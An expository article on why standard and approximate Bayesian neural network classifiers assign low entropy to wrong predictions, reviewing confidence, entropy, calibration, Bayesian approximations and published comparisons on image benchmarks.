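# Overconfidence of standard and Bayesian neural networks on their misclassifications

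## Confidence, entropy and Bayesian neural networks

A neural network classifier gives each input a probability for every class in a fixed list and predicts the class with the largest probability. Users commonly treat that probability as a measure of how far to trust the prediction, which is misleading when the network gives a wrong answer with a probability close to 1. Researchers hoped that Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many plausible versions of the same network, would give lower probabilities to wrong answers. These networks need approximations to be computationally practical, and the approximate versions only partly achieve this.

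*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents a collection of photographs of ordinary animals and objects that image classifiers get wrong. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, labels one photograph of a fox squirrel a sea lion with 99% confidence. It labels a dragonfly a manhole cover, also at 99%. The team estimated human accuracy on the collection at about 90%. The collection is not a representative sample of photographs, though. To build it, the team downloaded large numbers of labelled pictures, deleted those that ResNet-50 networks classified correctly, and picked clear ones by hand from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter and 80 entered the final set. The examples therefore show that confident errors on clear images exist, but not how common they are. The errors are not specific to ResNet-50, since DenseNet-121, which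 was not used in the selection, gets only about 2% of the collection right.

A high-confidence error does the most harm when a system acts on its confidence and nobody checks the prediction. Such a system usually accepts a prediction if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the input to a person. Under this rule, high-confidence errors "propagate silently" (Shin and Kim, 2026, *A Canary in the Neural Mine*). Ecologists use the rule on camera-trap pictures, which are too numerous to check by hand. According to the review *Innovations in Camera Trapping Technology and Approaches*, users assume that classifications above the threshold are correct and do not verify them. A Serengeti project could process 99.3% of its images this way and still match its volunteers' 96.6% accuracy.

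How much overconfident errors matter depends on the use. Anschau, Denman and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Thresholds*, estimated the abundance of wallabies and pademelons on an Australian island, first from detections that three people had spent about two weeks checking, then from unchecked detections above a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.75 the two estimates were very close, so a population count can tolerate some wrong labels. Errors matter more to a laboratory that needs the right answer for each image. In *Two-Stage Probabilistic Classification of Sperm Identity and Morphology*, the model accepted 1,974 images at a threshold of 0.80 and referred 973 for review. It misclassified 125 of the accepted images, and a reviewer who saw only the referred ones would catch none of these errors.

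### Logits, softmax, confidence and predictive entropy

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ real numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. Shin and Kim write this layer as $z(x) = W\phi(x) + b$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from the input $x$, and $W$ and $b$ are trained weights. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

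$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The $K$ values are positive and sum to 1. The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_c(x)$, and the confidence is that value, $\max_c p_c(x)$, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Below, a standard network is a classifier with one fixed set of trained weights and a softmax output.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them has no effect. Multiplying them all by a number greater than 1, however, can raise the confidence without changing the predicted class. For example, if nine of ten logits are 0 and the tenth is 3.5, the confidence is 0.79, and doubling all the logits raises it to 0.99.

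The probabilities also sum to 1 over the listed classes for every input, so the softmax has no value for "none of these". Hendrycks and colleagues made a second collection, of images of things outside the list, including the Sun's photosphere, which ResNet-50 labels a jellyfish with 99% confidence. Flagging such inputs is a separate task called out-of-distribution detection. An error in the narrower sense is an input whose correct label is on the list but which the network gives a different label.

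Confidence looks at one class only. Predictive entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H[p(x)] = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c(x)\,\ln p_c(x)$$

A class with probability 0 contributes 0 to the entropy. Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For ten classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $\ln 10 = 2.30$, when all classes are equally likely. An even split between two classes gives $\ln 2 = 0.69$.

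| Ten-class prediction | Confidence | Predictive entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All probability on one class | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 on one class, the rest spread evenly over nine | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 on one class, the rest spread evenly over nine | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Even split between two classes | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 on one class, the rest spread evenly over nine | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Uniform over all ten | 0.10 | 2.30 |

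Confidence and entropy can disagree about which of two predictions is more uncertain. A prediction with 0.60 on one class and the remainder spread thinly over the others has higher confidence than an even two-way split, but more than twice the entropy. The disagreement disappears when confidence is close to 1. At a confidence of 0.99 with ten classes, the entropy must lie between 0.056 and 0.078, however the remaining 0.01 is distributed. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports that, for one ten-class image classifier, the rank correlation between confidence and entropy on the test images rounds to 1.000. So with few classes, switching from confidence to entropy will not uncover confident errors.

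Comparing entropies across papers requires knowing the number of classes and the base of the logarithm. With $K$ classes, the maximum entropy is $\ln K$ nats. This is 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so an entropy of 0.7 nats is a much smaller fraction of the maximum there than with ten classes. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which give entropy in bits and make every value 1.44 times larger.

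### Prior, posterior and prediction

Standard training looks for one setting of the weights $w$. It minimises the negative log-likelihood of the training labels, or cross-entropy,

$$L(w) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \ln p(y \mid x, w)$$

over the training set $D$, and keeps the result. A finite training set cannot pin the weights down completely. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, traces part of the overconfidence of standard networks to this step, because a single estimate throws away the uncertainty that remains.

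A Bayesian neural network keeps it. The designer first chooses a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights that holds before any data arrive, often a Gaussian centred on zero. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the likelihood of the training data into a posterior, the distribution over weights given the data:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$$

Settings that explain the training labels well and are plausible under the prior get a high posterior density. To classify a new input, the network averages the predictions of all settings, each weighted by its posterior density. No formula solves this integral for a neural network, so in practice one draws $M$ sets of weights $w_1, \dots, w_M$ from the posterior and averages their softmax outputs:

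$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

The predicted class, the confidence and the predictive entropy of a Bayesian network come from this average, by the same definitions as before.

The average prediction of the sampled networks can be less confident than the individual predictions. Suppose that, for an image of a fox squirrel, half of the networks put all their probability on "fox squirrel" and half on "sea lion". Each prediction has an entropy of 0, while the average gives both classes 0.5 and has an entropy of 0.69. But if every network gives "sea lion" a probability of 0.99, so does the average. Averaging therefore helps flag an error only if the sampled networks' predictions differ on that input.

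Drawing samples from the posterior is hard because a modern network has millions of weights and the posterior has many separate regions that fit the data well. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) gets as close to the exact posterior as possible, regardless of the computation required, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC simulates a particle sliding over the posterior surface and computes the gradient on the entire training set at every step. The team spread the work over 512 specialised chips, and a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They offer the results as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and do not propose HMC for practical use. The networks' predictions changed little with the width of the prior, which eases one common worry about Bayesian networks,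 though the experiments used small image and text benchmarks.

### Approximations in common use

An approximate Bayesian network replaces the posterior with a distribution that takes less computation. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the methods in use. Most of them keep the averaging formula and differ in where the sampled weights come from.

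Mean-field variational inference stands a simple Gaussian $q(w)$ in for the posterior. Every weight has its own mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and varies independently of all the others. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise an objective that Huang gives as

$$F(q) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[L(w)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The first term favours weights that fit the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and it keeps $q$ close to the prior. With $\beta = 1$, minimising $F$ is equivalent to finding the Gaussian of this form with the smallest KL divergence to the true posterior. Each training step draws weights as $w_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is standard normal noise, so that the loss can be differentiated with respect to $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$.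 To make a prediction, one draws several sets of weights from the trained Gaussian and averages the network's outputs.

Monte Carlo dropout needs no new training method. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step, which keeps the units from depending too closely on one another. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network many times with different units randomly switched off each time, and average the softmax outputs. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this counts as Bayesian because it corresponds to variational inference with a particular $q$, in which fixed weights are multiplied by random masks of zeros and ones.

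The Laplace approximation starts from the most probable weights under the posterior, found by ordinary training, and fits a Gaussian centred on them. Its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at that point, so the Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. The Hessian has as many rows and columns as the network has weights, so practical versions approximate it in factors or apply the method only to the last layer, which leaves the features of the earlier layers fixed. Predictions are averaged over the Gaussian, either by sampling or with a closed-form approximation.

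Stochastic-gradient sampling uses the training loop as a sampler. In its best-known version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, each update takes a gradient step on a small batch of data and then adds random noise matched to the step size. The noise keeps the weights moving through regions of high posterior density instead of settling into a minimum, and copies of the weights saved along the way serve as samples. Small batches make the method computationally practical but also bias it. Izmailov and colleagues point out that these methods leave out the accept-or-reject step that corrects the errors of HMC, and that the random choice of batches adds further noise.

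A deep ensemble averages the softmax outputs of $M$ networks, commonly five, that have the same architecture but are trained from different random starting weights.

Researchers disagree about whether deep ensembles are Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed them in 2017 as a non-Bayesian method, and nothing in the procedure draws the members from a posterior. Each member is the endpoint of an optimisation run, and the number of runs ending in a region need not reflect that region's posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that averaging the members' predictions still approximates the Bayesian average, because runs from different starting points end in different regions of good fit, whereas a Gaussian around one solution covers only one region. Izmailov and colleagues lent this some support by using HMC as a reference. They found that the predictions of deep ensembles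 were closer to HMC than those of standard variational inference, and about as close as those of Langevin dynamics. Anchored ensembles, a variant in which training pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior, have a stronger claim to being Bayesian.

Gillis and Trappenberg compare the costs, taking the training and use of one standard network as the unit:

| Method | Source of the sampled weights | Training | Prediction |
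|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | Gaussian fitted during training | 2 | one per sample |
| Monte Carlo dropout | random masks on one trained network | 1 | one per sample |
| Laplace, last layer | Gaussian fitted after training | none beyond the original run | 1, plus the curvature matrix |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | saved copies from a noisy training run | high | one per sample |
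| Deep ensemble | separate training runs | one per member | one per member |

### Average entropy and mutual information

With several sampled networks one can ask where the predictive entropy comes from. Write $p_m$ for the class distribution of sampled network $m$ and $\bar p$ for the average of all $M$. Then

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{average entropy of the samples}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{MI}}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

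Mutual information is the entropy of the networks' average predicted distribution minus the average entropy of their individual distributions. It is never negative, and it equals 0 when all the networks predict the same distribution.

With two networks and two classes, the predictive entropy is 0.69 if both networks give 0.5 to each class, and all of it is average entropy. If one network puts all its probability on the first class and the other puts all of it on the second, the predictive entropy is again 0.69, but all of it is mutual information. If both put all their probability on the same wrong class, all three quantities are 0, so splitting the entropy cannot reveal the error. A standard network has a single set of weights, so its mutual information is 0 on every input. Computing the split for a sampled network requires storing each sample's output, because the average output alone does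 not determine the split.

Many authors call the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty, meaning ambiguity in the input, and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty, meaning ignorance that more data could remove. Gillis and Trappenberg treat these labels as a modelling convention, because changing the model or its features can move the same variability from one category to the other. They also cite a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues, who showed that mutual information can stay low even when the networks disagree. For example, if one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the networks predict different classes, but the mutual information is 0.02 nats out of a total entropy of 0.69. Schweighofer and colleagues proposed averaging the KL divergence between every pair of networks instead. That measure has no upper limit, and a single near-zero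 probability can dominate it.

### Calibration and separation

A classifier is well calibrated if, among all inputs with confidence $r$, a fraction $r$ of its predictions is correct. It has good separation if its errors tend to have higher entropy or lower confidence than its correct predictions. Separation depends only on how the scores rank the predictions, not on the scale of the scores.

The classifier in *ShiftGuard* had a mean confidence of 0.981 on 1,000 images, which implies about 19 errors. Its accuracy was 92.4%, so it made 76. It was therefore poorly calibrated, but these two averages don't show whether it was less confident in its errors than in its correct predictions. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) found that networks' softmax probabilities helped to tell correct predictions from wrong ones, even though their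 average on the wrong ones was too high to treat as the probability of being correct.

A model can have either property without the other. Huang describes a model that ignores its input and assigns every class the same probability. If the classes are equally common, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same on every input, so it does not separate errors from correct answers. Another classifier could have a confidence of 0.999 on every correct answer and 0.99 on every error. Its separation would be perfect, but all of its errors would pass the sperm classifier's 0.80 threshold, and only someone who had looked at the scores of known errors would think to set the threshold at 0.995.

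## Comparing entropy on correct and wrong predictions

A direct way to test for confident errors is to compare the predictive entropy of correctly classified and misclassified test inputs. This requires only the labels and the class probabilities, so it works the same way for standard and approximate Bayesian networks. If errors have the same low entropy as correct predictions, looking for uncertain outputs will not reveal them.

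### Steps of the comparison

1. Hold out labelled test data that had no influence on the weights, the settings or the moment at which training stopped. The number of errors limits the precision of the result more than the number of images does. *Variational Inference to Measure Model Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a variational network that misclassified 94 of the 10,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST test set, 14 of them with confidence. That is 15% of the errors, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 24%.

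2. Compute one predictive distribution for each input. For a standard network this is the softmax output, and for an approximate Bayesian network the average over the samples. Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, for example, average 50 dropout passes per image. A Dirichlet network outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class, and these numbers describe a distribution over possible class probabilities. Its mean, $\alpha_c / \sum_j \alpha_j$, serves as the prediction.

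3. Take the predicted class from that same distribution and compare it with the label. A dropout network can predict one class with dropout on and another with it off, so mixing the two settings would put some inputs in the wrong group.

4. Compute the entropy of the distribution from step 2. With sampled networks the order matters. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, average the samples first and then take the entropy. Reversing the order gives the average entropy of the samples, which leaves out the mutual information.

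5. Compare the two groups by their medians, boxplots, cumulative curves and the share of errors near the maximum entropy.

Readers can tell whether a published entropy is in nats or bits from the confidence reported with it. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) shows a rotated handwritten 8 that a standard network labels a 6, with 99.95% confidence and an entropy of 0.0061. Another network correctly labels it an 8, with 49.7% confidence and an entropy of 2.16. With ten classes, 49.7% confidence allows an entropy of at most 1.80 nats, so these entropies must be in bits.

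### Medians, boxplots, cumulative curves and shares

The median entropy on errors is easy to report, but it can hide confident errors. Suppose two networks both have a median entropy of 0.67 nats on their errors. In the first, every error has an entropy between 0.5 and 0.8 nats. In the second, 40% of the errors have almost no entropy and the rest have around 0.7 nats or more. Only the second network has a serious problem with confident errors, which the median doesn't show.

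Mean entropy can also differ significantly between errors and correct predictions even when the two groups overlap. In *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026), a dropout network that identifies plant communities had a mean entropy of 1.79 on its errors and 1.51 on its correct predictions ($p \approx 10^{-10}$), a standardised difference of 0.716. If both groups were normally distributed with equal variance, a randomly chosen error would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct prediction only about 69% of the time.

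A boxplot adds the quartiles. The lower edge of the error box is the most useful line for this test, because a quarter of all errors have an entropy below it. However, a boxplot doesn't show sample size, so a box drawn from 1,000 errors looks as reliable as one drawn from 9,000 correct predictions. It also doesn't show whether the errors fall into two clusters, one with entropy near zero and one with much higher entropy.

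Histograms show clusters. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses them to compare total uncertainty on correct and wrong predictions for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (house numbers). The two groups overlapped more with the entropy-based measure than with a variance-based one. However, a histogram hides differences between values in the same bin. With ten equal bins from 0 to 2.30 nats, the first bin holds every ten-class prediction with a confidence above about 0.97, so the histogram doesn't distinguish an error at 0.97 from one at 0.9999.

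A cumulative curve needs no bins. For each entropy value $u$, it shows the share of the group with entropy of at most $u$. For wrong predictions, this is the share of errors that a filter would let through if it accepted every prediction with entropy up to $u$. Both curves rise to 1 regardless of group size, so the number of accepted errors is this share times the total number of errors. Most correct predictions have entropy close to zero, and a logarithmic entropy axis keeps that region readable.

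Krishnan and Tickoo work with a single threshold and sort predictions into four groups, by whether they are correct and whether they are certain. The variational network in *Variational Inference to Measure Model Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* supplies a worked example, although it used 95% credible intervals on the network's outputs, not an entropy threshold, to decide which predictions were certain:

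| MNIST test images | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,609 | 297 |
| Wrong | 14 | 80 |

Of the 94 errors, 80 (85%) are uncertain. With an entropy threshold, this share equals 1 minus the height of the error curve at that threshold. Krishnan and Tickoo also use a combined score, the share of all predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain, which is 96.9% here. A network that gave the same answers but was certain of all of them would score 99.1%, because it would gain the 297 correct but uncertain predictions and lose only the 80 uncertain errors. The combined score can therefore rise while confident errors become more common, at least when accuracy is high.

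Krishnan and Tickoo set the entropy threshold for uncertainty halfway between the mean entropy of a network's correct predictions and the mean entropy of its errors. A network with low entropy on all its predictions therefore gets a low threshold, and an error with the same entropy may count as uncertain for one network and certain for another.

The share of errors near maximum entropy counts only the most uncertain errors. For ten classes, 95% of the maximum is 2.19 nats, which a prediction can reach only if its confidence is 0.27 or less. Errors with entropies of 0.01 and 1.5 both fall below this threshold, so the share can be tiny whether a network makes few or many confident errors. It has to be compared with the corresponding share of correct predictions, because a network that is unsure about everything would score very well on errors alone.

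### Tsiligkaridis's comparison of five methods

Tsiligkaridis (2019), in *Information Aware Max-Norm Dirichlet Networks for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, made this comparison on two small image benchmarks, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, to test a new kind of Dirichlet network against existing methods. Fashion-MNIST consists of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Its network was a LeNet, an early convolutional design, with two convolutional layers of 20 and 50 filters and a dense layer of 500 units. The CIFAR-10 network followed the VGG pattern, with three blocks of 64, 128 and 256 filters and a dense layer of 256 units. Each test set has 10,000 images.

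The five methods were:

- L2, a standard network with weight decay
- Dropout, the same kind of network with Monte Carlo dropout
- EDL, or evidential deep learning, a Dirichlet network trained with a squared-error loss
- RKLPN, a Dirichlet prior network trained with a reverse KL divergence
- IAD, Tsiligkaridis's own information-aware Dirichlet network, whose loss penalises the largest error among the class probabilities

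The tables below give the published accuracies and medians. The error counts follow from the accuracies.

| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | Accuracy (%) | Errors | Median entropy, correct | Median entropy, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 91.4 | 860 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Dropout | 91.4 | 860 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| EDL | 91.6 | 840 | 0.58 | 1.50 |
| RKLPN | 92.5 | 750 | 0.48 | 1.19 |
| IAD | 90.6 | 940 | 0.20 | 2.30 |

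| CIFAR-10, VGG-style network | Accuracy (%) | Errors | Median entropy, correct | Median entropy, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 85.2 | 1,480 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Dropout | 86.7 | 1,330 | 0.14 | 1.10 |
| EDL | 87.8 | 1,220 | 0.55 | 1.26 |
| RKLPN | 85.1 | 1,490 | 0.41 | 1.16 |
| IAD | 85.6 | 1,440 | 0.29 | 1.51 |

Tsiligkaridis interprets the accompanying boxplots of the full entropy distributions as showing that the standard network is overconfident, since its entropies are concentrated at the low end for both correct and wrong predictions. EDL and RKLPN have higher entropy on errors, but also on correct predictions. On Fashion-MNIST, 63% of IAD's errors lie within 95% of maximum entropy, against 3% for RKLPN and 4% for EDL. IAD's advantage is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the median entropy of its errors is well below the maximum.

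### Reading the two tables critically

The standard network's median error is not extremely confident. With ten classes, its entropy of 0.67 nats implies a confidence between about 0.60, if the remaining probability is all on one other class, and 0.87, if it is spread evenly over the other nine. A user would therefore have some warning. The median correct prediction, by comparison, has a confidence of about 0.999.

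The case for overconfidence therefore depends on the errors with below-median entropy, about 430 on Fashion-MNIST and 740 on CIFAR-10. The tables do not show how many of these have an entropy below 0.08 nats, the level at which a ten-class prediction is about 99% confident. Anyone repeating the test should report how many errors and how many correct predictions fall below that level, because these counts would be better evidence for or against overconfidence than either median.

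Monte Carlo dropout raised the median entropy of errors by 0.26 nats on both benchmarks. It also raised the median for correct predictions, by 0.16 nats on Fashion-MNIST and 0.12 on CIFAR-10, so part of the increase is a general move towards less peaked predictions. On Fashion-MNIST, dropout looks better than the standard network when measured by the difference between the two medians (0.76 nats against 0.66), but much worse when measured by their ratio (about 5.5 against 67). The standard network's ratio is larger only because its correct predictions have almost no entropy, so ratios can mislead. *Uncertainty Quantification in Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Laves, Ihler and Ortmaier, 2019) reported that the mean uncertainty of wrong diagnoses was 4.6 to 8.1 times that of correct ones. It measured variance instead of entropy, but a large ratio can again come from very small values on correct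 cases, and it does not show how many errors had low uncertainty.

Entropy values are also hard to compare across methods. On Fashion-MNIST, EDL's median entropy on correct predictions is 0.58, close to the standard network's median of 0.67 on wrong predictions. An entropy threshold that suits one of these networks would not work for the other.

The methods also make different errors. On Fashion-MNIST, IAD made 940 and RKLPN made 750. A method that turns borderline correct predictions into borderline errors raises the median entropy of its errors, even if its confident errors stay just as confident. About 23 of RKLPN's 750 errors were near maximum entropy. If IAD had made those same 750 errors plus 190 more, all near the maximum, about 23% of its errors would have been near maximum entropy, well below the actual 63%. The difference in accuracy therefore cannot explain most of this gap, but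 it could explain smaller ones, such as some of those between the medians on CIFAR-10. Repeating the comparison on the inputs that every method gets wrong would help guard against this effect. Those inputs are harder than the average error, so the result should supplement the full comparison.

Dropout is the only Bayesian method in the tables, so the results don't support claims about variational inference, the Laplace approximation or sampling methods. Tsiligkaridis justified limiting the comparison to dropout by citing earlier work in which Dirichlet networks outperformed Bayesian ones. But the same paper notes that this work covered unfamiliar and deliberately manipulated inputs, not uncertainty on ordinary test data. RKLPN was also trained without the out-of-distribution images it was designed to use, so its results may understate how well it can perform.

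Each cell holds a single number with no spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.1 nats could be noise. Training stopped when the "test/validation loss" had not improved for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). If that means the test set, the data were not fully held out.

The largest question is whether higher entropy on errors makes them easier to find. Tsiligkaridis (2020), in *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks*, ran the same two architectures again and measured how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors. The score was the AUROC, the probability, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error:

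| Test set | Standard network | IAD |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.85 | 92.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.22 | 90.54 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 86.78 | 86.48 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | 84.90 | 82.97 |

On Fashion-MNIST the ranking is almost unchanged, although the median entropy of errors rose from 0.67 to 2.30. On the two harder sets, IAD ranks slightly worse than the standard network. IAD did better on a precision–recall score for finding errors, which rose from 47 to 62 on Fashion-MNIST and from 52 to 61 on CIFAR-10, so its most uncertain predictions included a higher proportion of errors. Still, most of the change in the medians was a change of scale, which matters to a user with a fixed threshold but much less to one who can set a new threshold for each network.

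The 2020 paper also draws cumulative curves, but of the probability each network gives to the true class. The clear separation between these curves has little to do with uncertainty, because a wrong prediction can never give the true class more than 0.5, and a correct ten-class prediction can never give it less than 0.1. The true class is also unknown when the network is in use, so no filter could use this probability directly.

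### Gast and Roth's earlier examples

Gast and Roth (2018) found the same pattern in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, a year before Tsiligkaridis. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and compared a standard softmax output layer with their own Dirichlet output layer. Bar charts show the ten class probabilities for selected test images. The softmax network put nearly all its probability on one class for most images, including several that it misclassified, such as a frog and an airplane. The Dirichlet network also misclassified those images, but with lower confidence and higher entropy. Other panels show images that only the softmax network or only the Dirichlet network misclassified.

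The pictures show what confident errors look like, but not how often they occur. To examine this, Gast and Roth plotted the entropy of every test prediction against its cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If a network's uncertainty tracks its mistakes, its loss should be higher where its entropy is higher. Confident errors have low entropy and high loss. For example, an error with a confidence of 0.99 leaves at most 0.01 for the true class, so its loss is at least 4.6. The correlation between entropy and loss was weak for the softmax network and strong for the Dirichlet network.

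In the paper's accuracy table, the Dirichlet network from the plot has a higher mean loss on CIFAR-10 than the softmax network (0.450 against 0.369), even though it is slightly more accurate (91.51% against 90.62%). Its entropy followed its losses more closely, but on average it gave the true class less probability. Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest mean loss, 0.327, but is missing from both the plot and the pictures. Gast and Roth ruled it out as impractical because it can need hundreds of passes per image.

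### Variational networks and larger studies

The experiments of 2018 and 2019 used small networks, small images and test data from the same source as the training data. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) adds a comparison missing from Tsiligkaridis's tables, between a standard network and mean-field variational inference, three other variational methods, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of each, all built on ResNet-50. The networks decide from a photograph of the retina whether a patient needs referral for diabetic eye disease. With two classes, the maximum entropy is 0.69 nats. Every method ran with six random seeds.

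In one test, the networks were trained on images of eyes with at most moderate disease and then tested on severe cases. Separate histograms of uncertainty for correct and wrong predictions showed many wrong predictions with uncertainty near zero for three methods: the standard network, the mean-field network and a variational method that puts distributions on only a small part of each weight matrix. Some of these errors were missed cases of severe disease, which a doctor who reviewed only the uncertain images would never see. Dropout did better when the most uncertain cases were referred to doctors. It reached 100% accuracy on the remaining cases at a referral rate of about 50%, nearly 20 percentage points lower than the standard network needed.

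So a variational network can make as many confident errors as a standard one, which a table with dropout as its only Bayesian method cannot show. The ranking of the methods changed, however, when the same team used photographs from India to test networks trained on American patients. The mean-field network was then the most reliable of the single networks after referral, and the standard network was among the worst. A ranking from one dataset, including Tsiligkaridis's, is therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for another.

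Larger studies also present the comparison differently. Krishnan and Tickoo applied mean-field variational inference to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and plotted the share of errors that count as uncertain across a range of entropy thresholds. They rescaled the thresholds to between 0 and 1 because the methods produce entropies of different sizes. The curves, for blurred images, show how many errors have low entropy, which the median entropies of correct and wrong predictions do not. The variational network with the highest share of uncertain errors under blur was one that Krishnan and Tickoo had trained with an additional loss for this purpose.

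Ruijs and colleagues still used the older display, showing entropy separately for correct and wrong predictions in each class of Fashion-MNIST. They tested dropout versions of two networks, a hierarchical VGG16 and the smaller GoogLeNet. The VGG16 had low entropy on correct predictions and clearly higher entropy on errors. The gap was narrower for GoogLeNet, but GoogLeNet was much better calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence, was 1.37%, against 5.61% for the VGG16. Ruijs and colleagues suspect that the VGG16's sharp separation is a sign of overfitting.

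In the class-by-class results, GoogLeNet without dropout misclassified 330 of 1,000 shirts and 241 of 1,000 coats, mostly as other upper-body garments. If these counts come from its best run, with 89.72% accuracy, the two classes account for more than half of its errors. For VGG16, the entropy gap between correct and wrong predictions was noticeably smaller for shirts, its worst class, than for other classes. A median over all errors mixes the classes, so it could look satisfactory even when the most common mistake carries little extra uncertainty.

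Many comparisons of Bayesian and standard networks never make the split at all. Mitros and Mac Namee (2019), in *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation*, tested dropout and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in training. They reported accuracy and calibration error, and used entropy only to compare familiar classes with classes they had left out of training. A reader can still extract something from such averages. If a network has accuracy $a$ and mean confidence $\bar c$, its correct predictions can have a confidence of at most 1, so the mean confidence of its errors satisfies

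$$\bar c_{\text{wrong}} \;\ge\; \frac{\bar c - a}{1 - a}$$

*VIKING* (2025), which introduces a variational method, reports accuracy and mean confidence for several kinds of network on MNIST. The standard network had an accuracy of 0.986 and a mean confidence of 0.996, so its errors had a mean confidence of at least about 0.7. IVON, another variational method, had an accuracy of 0.989 and a mean confidence of 0.990, which gives a lower bound of only about 0.1. Its errors could still have had confidences of 0.9 or more if its confidences on correct predictions were a little below 1. Only the entropies or confidences of the errors themselves could show whether they did.

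## How much uncertainty a wrong prediction should carry

If a network's probabilities are exactly right and it makes 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.99, about 10 of them will be wrong, and those errors will have low entropy. Low entropy on some errors therefore doesn't prove overconfidence. To know how many such errors to expect, a tester needs a calibrated reference, which is the confidence or entropy that errors would have if the model's probabilities were exactly right.

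### Expected errors at each confidence

Suppose a model makes $n(c)$ predictions with confidence $c$. If it is well calibrated, a fraction $1-c$ of them is wrong, so it makes $(1-c)\,n(c)$ errors at that confidence on average. The mean confidence of all its errors is then

$$\bar c_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\sum_c c\,(1-c)\,n(c)}{\sum_c (1-c)\,n(c)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[c(1-c)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-c]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all test predictions, right and wrong. The formula uses only the confidences, so a tester can compute the reference before looking at any labels.

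Take a model that makes 1,000 predictions at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Predictions | Errors if calibrated | Errors of an overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 8 | 24 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 63 | 79 |

The calibrated model has a mean confidence of $(8 \times 0.99 + 30 \times 0.80 + 25 \times 0.50)/63 = 0.705$ on its errors. About one error in eight has a confidence of 0.99, even though the model's probabilities are correct.

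The last column shows a model with the same confidences but 24 errors at 0.99. A calibrated model would be expected to make eight of these errors, and the other 16 reflect overconfidence. Yet the mean confidence on errors rises only from 0.705 to 0.763. The expected calibration error is also only 1.6 percentage points, because the 800 confident predictions are off by two percentage points and the other 200 are calibrated. A tester who looked only at these averages could miss that the model makes three times as many confident errors as expected.

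The number of errors also varies by chance. If 800 predictions each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the standard deviation is 2.8 errors. Getting 24 errors is far too many to be luck, but a calibrated model would make 12 or more about one time in nine.

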